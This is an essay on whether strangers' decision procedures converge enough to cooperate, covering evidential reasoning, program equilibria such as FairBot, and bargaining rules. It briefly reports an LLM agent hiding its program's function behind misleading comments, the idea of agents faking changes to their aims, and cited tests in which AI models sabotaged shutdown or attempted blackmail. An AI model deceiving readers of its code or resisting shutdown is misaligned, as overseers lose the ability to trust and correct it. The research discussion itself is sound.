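*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents come to be similar. They may share an origin, like AI systems built on the same base model or organisms with the same genes, or they may separately arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. Independently built agents have no shared origin, so any similarity between them must have arisen the second way.

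Hofstadter's argument then runs as follows when an agent applies it to a stranger:

1. The stranger is rational, and so am I.
2. Rational agents make the same choice in the same game.
3. The stranger will therefore choose whatever I choose.
4. Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, so I should cooperate.

The second step assumes convergence, so using the argument to show that rational strangers would converge is circular. Two causal decision theorists also satisfy the first three steps, and both defect. Lewis pointed out that two partners can be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality, so their likeness is not a sign that they are rational.

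The argument is not circular if the agent has observed how similarly others choose instead of deducing it from their rationality. Suppose a trading station has recorded many single encounters between agents of separate origins. Agents that cooperated had a partner who cooperated 80 percent of the time, and agents that defected had a partner who defected 75 percent of the time. Then 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.75 = 5.4, which is above 5, so an evidential reasoner who considers itself a typical visitor should cooperate. If similar visitors had sought each other out, however, the record would be weak evidence about a random stranger.

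Partial similarity can be enough too. Suppose a share *s* of strangers reason exactly as the agent does and so make the same choice, while the rest cooperate with a fixed probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*)*q* and defecting 1 + 4(1 − *s*)*q*, so cooperating is better when

*s* > (1 + *q*)/(3 + *q*).

The required share is 1/3 if none of the others cooperate and 1/2 if all of them do. Requiring only that share is a much weaker premise than Hofstadter's. But reasoning exactly alike includes having a similar estimate of *s*. If one evidential reasoner puts *s* at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.2, the first cooperates and the second defects. Without a common prior, nothing ensures that their estimates agree.

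We have better reason to expect similar solutions in engineering than in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Bridge builders on two planets would learn much the same mechanics because bridges built on bad mechanics fall down. A civilization with the wrong view of the dilemma gets no comparable correction, because it sees what it earned but never sees what a similar agent would have done if the civilization had chosen differently.

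### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues propose a model in which evidential reasoning arises from ordinary Bayesian prediction. In standard theory, an agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own actions as inputs from outside that environment. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. When such an agent considers an action, it raises the probability of universes in which it would act that way and estimates its reward. It then chooses the action with the highest estimate. If most of the likely universes in which it cooperates also contain a cooperating opponent, its estimate for cooperating will be high.

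Meulemans and colleagues define a solution concept for such agents, the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to the others', and nothing that happens may contradict those beliefs. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium of this kind. If each agent believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does, both cooperate and neither observes anything that contradicts its belief.

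The main theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which agents see each other's actions. If each agent has a grain of truth and gives every possible history some probability, their play comes close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, which need not be cooperative. In an example by Meulemans and colleagues, two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Each begins with some probability that the other is an identical copy, and otherwise treats it as a random draw from a list of policies. With these payoffs, cooperating is better than defecting once the probability of a copy exceeds one half.

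The agents are in fact identical, so they always make the same move, and every match is evidence that they are copies. Let *m*ₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from the list defects *k* times in a row against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the agents switch to permanent cooperation if

α > *m*ₖ/(1 + *m*ₖ).

Suppose α is 0.1 and *m*ₖ is 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ. After three rounds the right side is about 0.14, and after four it is just under 0.1, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. If the list instead gave a probability of 0.2 to policies that always defect against a defector, the right side would never fall below 1/6, and the agents would defect forever. Each outcome is a subjective embedded equilibrium, and the prior determines which one the agents reach. The cooperative case also involves actual copies discovering that they are copies, so it differs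 from an encounter between strangers.

Other results give even less support to a prediction about strangers. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, which evaluates every agent by one agreed account of how their policies depend on each other. Their proof that agents converge to it assumes that all agents start with the same probabilities over the same universes. In a more general setting, where agents see only part of what happens and must learn their rewards, any combination of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that changing its policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never changes its policy and never tests the belief.

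In the same setting, an agent's decision theory can be hard to identify from its behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that reasons causally but thinks its environment may copy its moves. If it initially assigns this a high enough probability, it also learns to cooperate with its double. Its belief is false, since the double is a separate agent, but it can behave the same way as an evidential reasoner.

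### Whether a simplicity prior favours similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues give a reason why an agent should expect others to resemble it. Suppose it assigns each universe a probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, in keeping with Occam's razor. If two unrelated agents each take 100 bits to describe, together they take about 200. Two copies take little more than 100, because the description can use the same program twice. A universe with copies therefore starts out far more probable than any particular universe with two different agents of that length. (There are also far more of the latter, which offsets some or all of this advantage when one adds them up.)

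Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's beliefs about itself are never independent of its beliefs about its environment, whatever programming language is used to measure the length of the descriptions. This connection can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of agent and environment. The proof uses pairs constructed to share a program, so it doesn't show that any two particular strangers are similar. Meulemans and colleagues also show that beliefs with this connection predict at least as well on average as the corresponding beliefs without it, but the average weights each universe by the probability that the connected beliefs assign to it.

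The argument from description length has another weakness when applied to strangers. It relies on saving bits by describing two agents with one program. But the shortest description of a universe might consist of its physical laws and starting conditions, from which all its agents follow. Such a description doesn't list the agents' programs, so making two of them alike need not shorten it. Simple physics could easily produce very different minds. An agent may also have plenty of evidence that would lower its initial probability of having met a copy, such as the other's body and technology.

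These results are also about idealized agents. No computer can run the agents that consider every computable universe, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lack a grain of truth. Their agents must also share an oracle, as in the construction by Wyeth and colleagues, and in one of the two versions they must share a prior too.

Practical agents that predict their own actions can learn to cooperate for a different reason. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, some of which predicted their own moves, to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate when they played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn strategies that depended only on the previous round. Agents that trained only with each other ended up defecting,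 as did agents that were told from the start whom they faced. Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion. An agent that adapts to its opponent during a game can be pushed toward cooperating, and two such agents push each other. Because this mechanism works by influencing later rounds, it doesn't support cooperating in a single round on the grounds that one's own choice is evidence about the other's.

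### Cooperating on a measured similarity

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proposed in 2023 that agents could cooperate if they received a signal of how similar they were. Each agent adopts a rule for responding to the signal, and the signal depends on how different their rules are. For example, both could use the rule "cooperate if the signal indicates that we are the same, and otherwise defect". An agent that switches to constant defection changes the signal and so loses the other's cooperation.

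This should persuade a causal decision theorist too, because the choice of rule now affects what the other agent sees. The signal can also be quite unreliable. Suppose each agent gets its own report, which wrongly says "different" about identical rules 10 percent of the time. Two agents using the rule above then average

0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89.

If the report wrongly reads "same" for different rules with probability *f*, an agent that always defects averages 1 + 4*f*, which is less than 2.89 when *f* is below about 0.47.

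Such a signal is hard for strangers to get. Someone has to build an instrument that compares how two unrelated agents decide, and both agents have to trust it. They would also have to agree on what counts as similar, since two agents may be built very differently and still use the same rule. Even with a perfect instrument, it remains an equilibrium for both agents to always defect, so each would need a reason to expect the other to use the signal.

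### Unequal games and distant agents

In a symmetric game, an evidential reasoner facing a copy can choose the best strategy for both to follow. In Chicken, if each copy holds with probability *h*, each averages 3(1 − *h*²), which is highest when *h* is 0. So copies should both yield and get 3, more than the 8/3 from the randomized equilibrium, although each would gain by holding if the other's choice were fixed. Sometimes the best shared strategy is random. Hofstadter described a prize that goes to one of twenty people if exactly one of them claims it. If all must follow the same rule, each should claim it with probability 1/20, which gives a 38 percent chance that someone wins.

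Most encounters between strangers are asymmetric, and in those "do as I do" may not specify an action. Suppose Ada can send Ben up to 10 units of metal and Ben can send Ada up to 10 units of fuel, with no way to enforce a deal. Sending a unit lowers the sender's payoff by 1, while each unit of metal raises Ben's payoff by 3 and each unit of fuel raises Ada's by 2. Each might expect the other to do the same, but that could mean sending equal quantities or sending amounts that give both an equal gain.

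| What counts as "the same" | Ada sends | Ben sends | Ada gains | Ben gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quantities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal gains | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Ada does better if "the same" means equal gains, and Ben does better if it means equal quantities. The second row also requires a common scale for their utilities, which they may not have. Even if both are evidential reasoners and know it, they still have to bargain over which acts correspond, because they prefer different correspondences.

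In a 2017 paper on cooperation across a multiverse, Oesterheld applied evidential reasoning to agents that can never meet. He argued that in a large enough universe, many agents reason alike but value different things. If one of them gives some weight to the others' values, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are giving some weight to its own. Suppose one agent values moss anywhere in the universe and can make either 2 units of moss or 10 of music. Another values music anywhere and can make either 2 units of music or 10 of moss. If each makes what the other values, each gets 10 units of what it values instead of 2. With only these two agents, this is worth doing on evidential grounds if the probability that both make the same choice, whether to serve the other's values or their own, is above 0.6.

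With many agents, a much weaker correlation could be enough to favor helping. An agent gives up 2 units of moss only once, but its choice may be evidence about millions of others. If its choice to help is evidence that raises each of a million agents' probability of producing 10 units of moss by 0.001, the expected evidential gain is 10,000 units. A causal decision theorist would ignore this gain because helping doesn't cause it. The agents would also have to work out what the others value and how much weight to give each value, with no feedback to correct them. "Help as I would want to be helped" applies to more situations than "do as I do", but two agents could still interpret it differently.

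### Whether rational agents would agree on a decision theory

Philosophers have not agreed on a decision theory. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 39 percent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, about 31 percent favoured taking only the opaque box, and the rest gave some other answer. Most of them had probably read the same arguments. Meulemans and colleagues consider causal decision theory correct for an agent that is separate from the system it is modelling, and evidential reasoning more natural for an agent that is part of it. Lewis knew that his choice was evidence about his partner's, but saw no reason to act on that evidence.

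Another candidate is functional decision theory, under which an agent should ask what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output everywhere that procedure is running. Meulemans and colleagues object that nobody has yet defined mathematically what it would mean for a fixed procedure to produce an output it doesn't actually produce.

Capable agents might not settle the question by redesigning themselves. A causal decision theorist that knows it will soon be copied has a good reason to make itself cooperate with its copies, because the change will cause all of them to cooperate. But it has no such reason to cooperate with a stranger, whose way of reasoning it didn't cause. Agents that improve themselves could therefore converge on cooperating with their own copies while still defecting against strangers in single encounters.

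Selection wouldn't necessarily favour evidential reasoning either. Suppose a share *e* of a population consists of evidential reasoners who cooperate because they know they reason alike, and the rest are causal decision theorists who defect. If pairs meet at random, the cooperators average 3*e* and the defectors 1 + 4*e*, so the defectors always do better and their share grows. Once *e* falls below 1/3, evidential reasoners who know this expect to do better by defecting, so they defect too. Everyone then gets 1, and selection no longer favours either theory. The result would be different if evidential reasoners could recognize each other and cooperate only among themselves.

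## Check whether the agents can read each other's programs

Two agents that can read each other's programs before acting can each see how the other will decide, so neither has to infer the other's choice from its own. Each also knows that the other is reading its program, so it can change what the other does by running a different program. Even a causal decision theorist therefore has a reason to care which program it runs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

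Game theorists call this situation a program game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. If the players submit *p* and *q*, the first player's payoff is

*u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)),

where *p*(*q*) is the action *p* takes after reading *q*. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by submitting a different program alone. Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its name in 2004, though Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described cooperative programs of this kind in the 1980s. The "programs" need not be software. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count company bylaws and constitutions, as long as the other side can inspect them.

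### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects, so it is an equilibrium for both players to submit it.

This program is nearly useless between strangers. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the original will defect against a copy that differs only by a comment, even though the comment has no effect when the program runs. Two civilizations that both had this idea would almost certainly write the program differently, so both programs would defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of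 such programs to a war between "incompatible cliques". A designer could list other acceptable programs, but only those it had thought of in advance.

### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues analyse a more flexible program called FairBot, from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs because any program can be coded as a number. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

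It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they cooperate. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Suppose Ada and Ben have each written a FairBot in their own way.

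1. If there is a proof that Ada's program cooperates, Ben's program will find it and cooperate. The same is true with the names exchanged.
2. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of S would give a proof that each of them cooperates, so each would find the proof it needs and cooperate. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, because it follows directly from the two programs' code.
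4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove S.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. The theorem assumes that a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". If L were provable, the system could also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it could prove S. By the assumption, S would then be true. The system can therefore prove that S is true if L is provable, which is what L states. Since the system has proved L, it can also prove that L is provable, and S follows.

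Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this using the same theorem. If one player switched to a program that defects, FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too, so that player would get 1 instead of 3.

None of these steps requires the programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They can even use different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough mathematics to carry out the argument. Separately developed civilizations are more likely to share arithmetic than almost anything else, so strangers are much more likely to meet this requirement than to have identical programs. They would still have to understand each other's programming languages and agree on which action counts as cooperating.

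A small change to the rule can prevent mutual cooperation. Suppose a designer reverses the default, so that the program cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the five steps shows that two such programs both defect, even though their rule seems more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on the length of proofs, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Two well-meaning designers could end up with payoffs of 0 and 5 because they chose different defaults.

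FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Limited proofs and simulations

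No one could run FairBot as described, because no general procedure can determine whether a statement has a proof. In 2019, Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length, such as a million characters. Two of these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The search is finite but still impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues work out what such programs would do by proving theorems rather than running them.

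A program could instead run the other program and copy its action. Two programs that did this would simulate each other forever, but Caspar Oesterheld found a way around the problem in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. If ε is 0.1, each simulation has a 10 percent chance of ending the chain, and the expected number of nested simulations is

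(1 − ε)/ε = 0.9/0.1 = 9

for each of the two programs. About one chain in 200 reaches 50 simulations. Every chain ends with a program that cooperates, and each program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate. A constant defector facing this program would average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Lowering ε to 0.01 would cut the defector's average to 1.04 but raise the expected number of simulations to 99.

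The method fails with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.1, that is 1.8, so the expected number of simulations grows without limit.

These programs can cooperate with each other despite using very different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that any two of FairBot, a variant of FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulation-based program cooperate if PrudentBot is tolerant enough. The copy-only program cooperates with none of them. Tolerance matters because the simulation-based program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. With ε at 0.1, it defects against one 90 percent of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires its opponent to do so at least 85 percent of the time will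 cooperate with it, while one that requires 95 percent will defect.

This is some of the best evidence that agents with different rules can still behave compatibly. However, the designers of these programs knew each other's work and were all aiming for the same kind of cooperation. Designers without that contact might choose the reversed default, or something none of these designers has thought of.

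### Many program equilibria

Program games have a folk theorem much like the one for repeated games. Any feasible payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if each player gets more than its floor. Each program contains a plan for both players. It carries out its own part if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise holds the other player to its floor. The players don't need to be patient, because a player that submits a different program is punished in the same round.

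For example, the unequal arrangement between a senior and a junior agent can now hold in a single encounter. The senior's program defects with probability 1/3 against the junior's, and the junior's always cooperates with the senior's. Each defects against every program except the other, so if two strangers both submit the senior's program, both defect. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Agents that can read each other's code can therefore cooperate in a single encounter, but they still have to select the same equilibrium.

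Duclaux and colleagues examined this choice in a library of eight simple programs, using prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found three groups of equilibria. One has full cooperation, one has full defection, and in the third both players cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and every population reached full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5 percent did.

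In some populations only a proof-based program like FairBot survived, while in most it coexisted with an unconditional cooperator and a version of tit for tat. All three cooperate with one another, so members of two such populations would cooperate on first meeting. Selection seems to help more here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where separate populations can settle on strategies that work badly together. But these populations all drew their programs from the same short list, which separate civilizations would not share.

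### Seeing only part of a program

An agent may be able to test another's program without reading it, or may know only what family it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such partial information is not always enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose a player can always change how its program acts without changing what the other side sees. The other program then can't reward or punish the change. For example, an agent that behaves well on every test but badly in the real encounter gets as much cooperation as one that behaves well in both. As a result, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomization are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

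They also tested intermediate cases with the library of eight programs. Each program received a probability for each opponent it might be facing, and cooperated if the total probability of acceptable opponents reached its caution level. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed. With a caution level of 0.8 and transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When transparency was 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

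More cautious programs generally needed more information. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14 when the information came from behaviour and 0.07 when it came from source code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Two strangers might therefore cooperate without understanding each other completely. But these programs started with a complete list of the eight things the other might be, and strangers would not have such a list.

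### Programs written by language models

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied whether language models can read and write such programs. The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time. It was still right 84.2 percent of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies by name. But with an error rate above 10 percent on a yes-or-no question, a model's prediction falls far short of proving that another agent will cooperate.

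In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program could read the other's code during play. After each game, each copy saw the opponent's program and the results and wrote a new program, for a total of ten programs per run. The researchers told some copies just to maximize their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt an opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour.

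All three types did best against cooperative opponents, and the deceptive ones did not substantially outscore their opponents. One deceptive agent planned to use harmless function names and misleading comments to make a program that predicted its opponent's next move look like a simple rule for chasing coins. An agent that can read another's program may therefore still not know what it does.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten attempts and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and relied on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play rather than readable code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate selection among the three types of agent. Populations playing the Coin Game ended up with only score maximizers, while those playing the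 prisoner's dilemma could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

In a separate test, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, 85.5 percent of their moves were cooperative. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated 305 times out of 306. This shows that separately written programs can cooperate without being exact copies of each other. But these programs had more in common than programs from unrelated authors would, because the same model wrote both and its instructions suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat.

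### Agents that rewrite what they want

Agents that can read another agent's program may also learn its utility function, which can give that agent a reason to change its utility function. Suppose an agent that values only moss needs help from a builder. The help would bring it 10 units of moss, and it promises a payment afterward that would leave it with 4 fewer. Once the work is done, paying would only reduce its moss, so a builder who can read the agent's aims refuses. But if the agent visibly changes its utility function so that breaking this promise would be worse than losing 4 units of moss, the builder accepts. The agent ends up with 6 more units of moss, so the change was worthwhile even by its original aims.

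An agent could also make itself harder to blackmail by adding a strong aversion to giving in. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, suggested in 2008 that a visible desire for revenge might similarly deter attackers.

Such changes could make agents with different origins more alike. An agent that values moss and another that values music could each adopt some of the other's aims, which would give both less reason to betray their alliance. Under intense competition, the changes might go much further. Suppose agents need allies to survive, and everyone prefers the ally whose utility function gives the most weight to loyalty. An agent that gives loyalty 51 percent of the weight will be chosen over one that gives it 50 percent, but will lose to one that gives it 52 percent. If this continues, the survivors will give nearly all the weight to being good allies and hard targets, and very little to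 moss or music, so their aims will be similar as well as their behaviour.

The argument works only if others can observe an agent's aims. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that machine learning produces agents whose goals are opaque, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An agent would often gain more by pretending to change its aims, or by hiding a mechanism that later restores the old ones, than by really changing them. Others would know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. Strangers would also have to agree on what a change means. Giving equal weight to moss and music, for instance, requires a common scale for measuring both.

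The competition must also be severe and must reward the same aims everywhere. An agent far more powerful than its neighbours has little need to please them. Even among equals, the best aims may depend on what the others want. If aggressive and passive agents meet in Chicken, aggression does better when it is rare and worse when it is common. With the payoffs used here, a mixed population settles at one-third aggressive agents, so competition preserves both types. Agents that can verify each other's aims might also agree to limit the competition. If agents have grown alike by competing with each other, they are no longer independent, so the argument gives little reason to expect two populations to be alike before they meet.

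Becoming more alike might not help the agents cooperate either. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which people choose the preferences of the AI agents that bargain for them. Each person may want an agent that is less eager to reach a deal, which could lead to a "race to the bottom". If two agents dividing 100 units both rewrite themselves to refuse less than 80, neither gets anything.

Finally, the agents must be willing to change their aims. An agent judges a proposed change by what it wants now, so it will normally keep its aims unless others reward it enough for changing them. A series of worthwhile changes could still end badly. Suppose the moss agent gives music half the weight in its aims, and then a powerful newcomer that loves music and hates moss offers an alliance if the agent adopts its aims. The agent might accept for the sake of music and end up destroying moss. It could guard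 against this by refusing any later change that conflicts with its original aims, but potential allies might then trust it less.

Current AI systems give little evidence about this premise. Hadfield and Koh ask whether AI agents would let people alter their preferences, and cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail people it believed were shutting it down. Resisting human control is different from refusing a change that would serve the agent's own aims. An agent may not need to change its aims if it can commit to a suitable program. For example, two FairBots can cooperate even if the agents using them have unrelated aims.

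## Judge a bargain: rules for dividing a gain

FairBot can search for a proof of cooperation because the prisoner's dilemma has only one act that counts as cooperating. In most bargains, many divisions would leave both sides better off than no agreement. Each of these counts as cooperating, but the two sides prefer different ones. As in the division game, two rational strangers who both want a deal can still lose it if their demands add up to more than there is to divide.

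A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division among those that leave both sides better off. Strangers who applied the same rule to the same facts would make compatible demands. Economists have derived several such rules from axioms, so a defender of the convergence view can at least name the axioms that every rational agent is supposed to accept.

### Nash's rule and its main rival

In Nash's model, a bargain consists of the possible agreements, the utility each would give to each side, and a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. The sides can also agree on a lottery between agreements. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the utilities of an agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ those of disagreement, Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains,

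(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The product looks arbitrary, but Nash derived it from four axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains roughly as follows:

1. The agreement is efficient, so no other would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
2. If swapping the two sides leaves the bargain unchanged, both get the same.
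3. Rescaling either side's utility makes no difference to which agreement the rule picks.
4. If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the rule still picks it.

No other rule satisfies all four axioms. We can set both disagreement utilities to zero and choose the scales so that the agreement with the largest product gives each side 1. No available agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and 1-1 otherwise would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric bargain in which the efficient agreements add up to exactly 2. The first two axioms require 1-1 in that larger bargain. The fourth requires the same choice when only the real agreements are available, and the third requires it on the original scales.

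Strangers have good reason to accept the third axiom, since utility has no natural unit. The second is harder for them to justify, because Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill. Without it, one side's gain can count for more than the other's. Kıbrıs describes a family of rules that raise one gain to the power *p* and the other to the power 1 − *p*, all of which satisfy the other three axioms.

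Theorists argue about the fourth axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms. Their rule finds the most each side could gain from any agreement that is no worse for the other than disagreement, then picks the efficient agreement that gives both sides the same fraction of their own maximum. As Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, both rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but Nash's adds the fourth axiom above, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's adds monotonicity. Monotonicity applies when new agreements become possible but one side's maximum stays the same. If the other side can now get at least as much as before for every utility the first might have, the other side must not end up with less.

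Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the best compromise in a bargain gives each side 75, and either side can get at most 100, which leaves the other with 0. Both rules pick 75 each. Then a new agreement becomes possible that gives side A 100 and side B 70. B has lost no options, and for nearly every utility A might get, B can now get more. But Nash's rule picks the new agreement, which cuts B from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule uses a lottery to give both sides about 77.

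Their rule can also give a result that is hard to defend. Suppose A persuades B to rule out any deal worth more than 77 to B. Nobody expected such a deal, but B's maximum falls from 100 to 77, and the rule then gives A about 93 and B about 72. Which of these results is worse seems to depend partly on taste, and perhaps on which kind of case a civilization's theorists met first.

### Dividing 100 units

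Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide. A's utility equals its share, B's equals the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The square root makes B cautious: 25 units for certain are worth 5 to it, as much as an even chance of 100 units or none. (Kıbrıs uses the same pair of utility functions for a negotiation over tariffs between the European Union and a country that wants to join.)

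If A gets *x* units, Nash's rule maximizes *x*√(100 − *x*). This is largest when *x* = 2(100 − *x*), so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. For Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A's maximum is 100 and B's is √100 = 10, so both get the same fraction when

*x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10,

which gives A 61.8. Someone who ignored utility and just divided the units equally would give A 50.

If A demands 66.7 by Nash's rule and B demands 38.2 by Kalai and Smorodinsky's, their demands total 104.9, more than the 100 units available, so both get nothing. If they swap rules, A demands 61.8 and B demands 33.3, so they reach a deal but leave 4.9 units unclaimed.

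Two other familiar rules choose the greatest total utility or equal gains in utility. Both depend on how the two utilities are scaled, so their recommendations change if we multiply B's utility by ten:

| Rule | A's share | A's share after multiplying B's utility by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Equal division of the units | 50 | 50 |
| Greatest total utility | 99.75 | 75 |
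| Equal gains in utility | 9.5 | 61.8 |

Even two followers of Nash's rule need to know each other's utilities, and each may have a reason to hide its own. Under this rule, an agent does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. If B could convince A that B's utility equalled B's share, the rule would produce an even split, and B would get 16.7 more units.

The two main rules often give similar results. Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, they would make the same trade, except that a lottery would let Jack keep the knife about 14 percent of the time. But this similarity helps little if the sides name their demands only once, because demands that exceed what is available by 4.9 units destroy the deal just as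 an excess of 40 would.

### Taking turns to make offers

The strongest argument for convergence in bargaining applies when strangers have time to talk and can correct a demand that was too high. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure in which two sides take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both sides would rather have a given share now than later.

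This game has many Nash equilibria. One side might plan to refuse anything below 90 units, and the other might plan to give in. Rubinstein kept only the subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each side's plan is a best reply from every point the game could reach. This rules out any threat to refuse an offer that the threatening side would do better to accept once it was made. Under his conditions only one equilibrium remains, and in it the responder accepts the first offer.

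We can work this out for A and B by supposing that each rejection carries a 10 percent chance that talks collapse for good, leaving both with nothing. Let *a* be what A gets under its own proposals and *b* what A gets under B's. Each side offers just enough to make accepting as good as rejecting for the other. Accepting and rejecting are equally good for A when *b* = 0.9*a*, and for B when √(100 − *a*) = 0.9√(100 − *b*). The solution is *a* = 70.1 and *b* = 63.1, so going first is worth 7 units to A. If the chance of collapse is only 1 percent, *a* is 67.0 and *b* is 66.3. As the chance approaches zero, both approach 66.7, which is Nash's solution.

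Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved this convergence both when the sides settle because talks might break down and when they settle because they are impatient. The utilities must reflect attitudes to risk in the first case and attitudes to delay in the second, so the same two agents could reach different divisions depending on their reason to settle.

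If impatience is the only reason to settle early, the shares depend on how patient each side is. When both sides value units in proportion to their number and offers follow each other quickly, A's share is *r*ᴮ/(*r*ᴬ + *r*ᴮ), where *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the two sides' discount rates. If B discounts the future at twice A's rate, A gets two-thirds.

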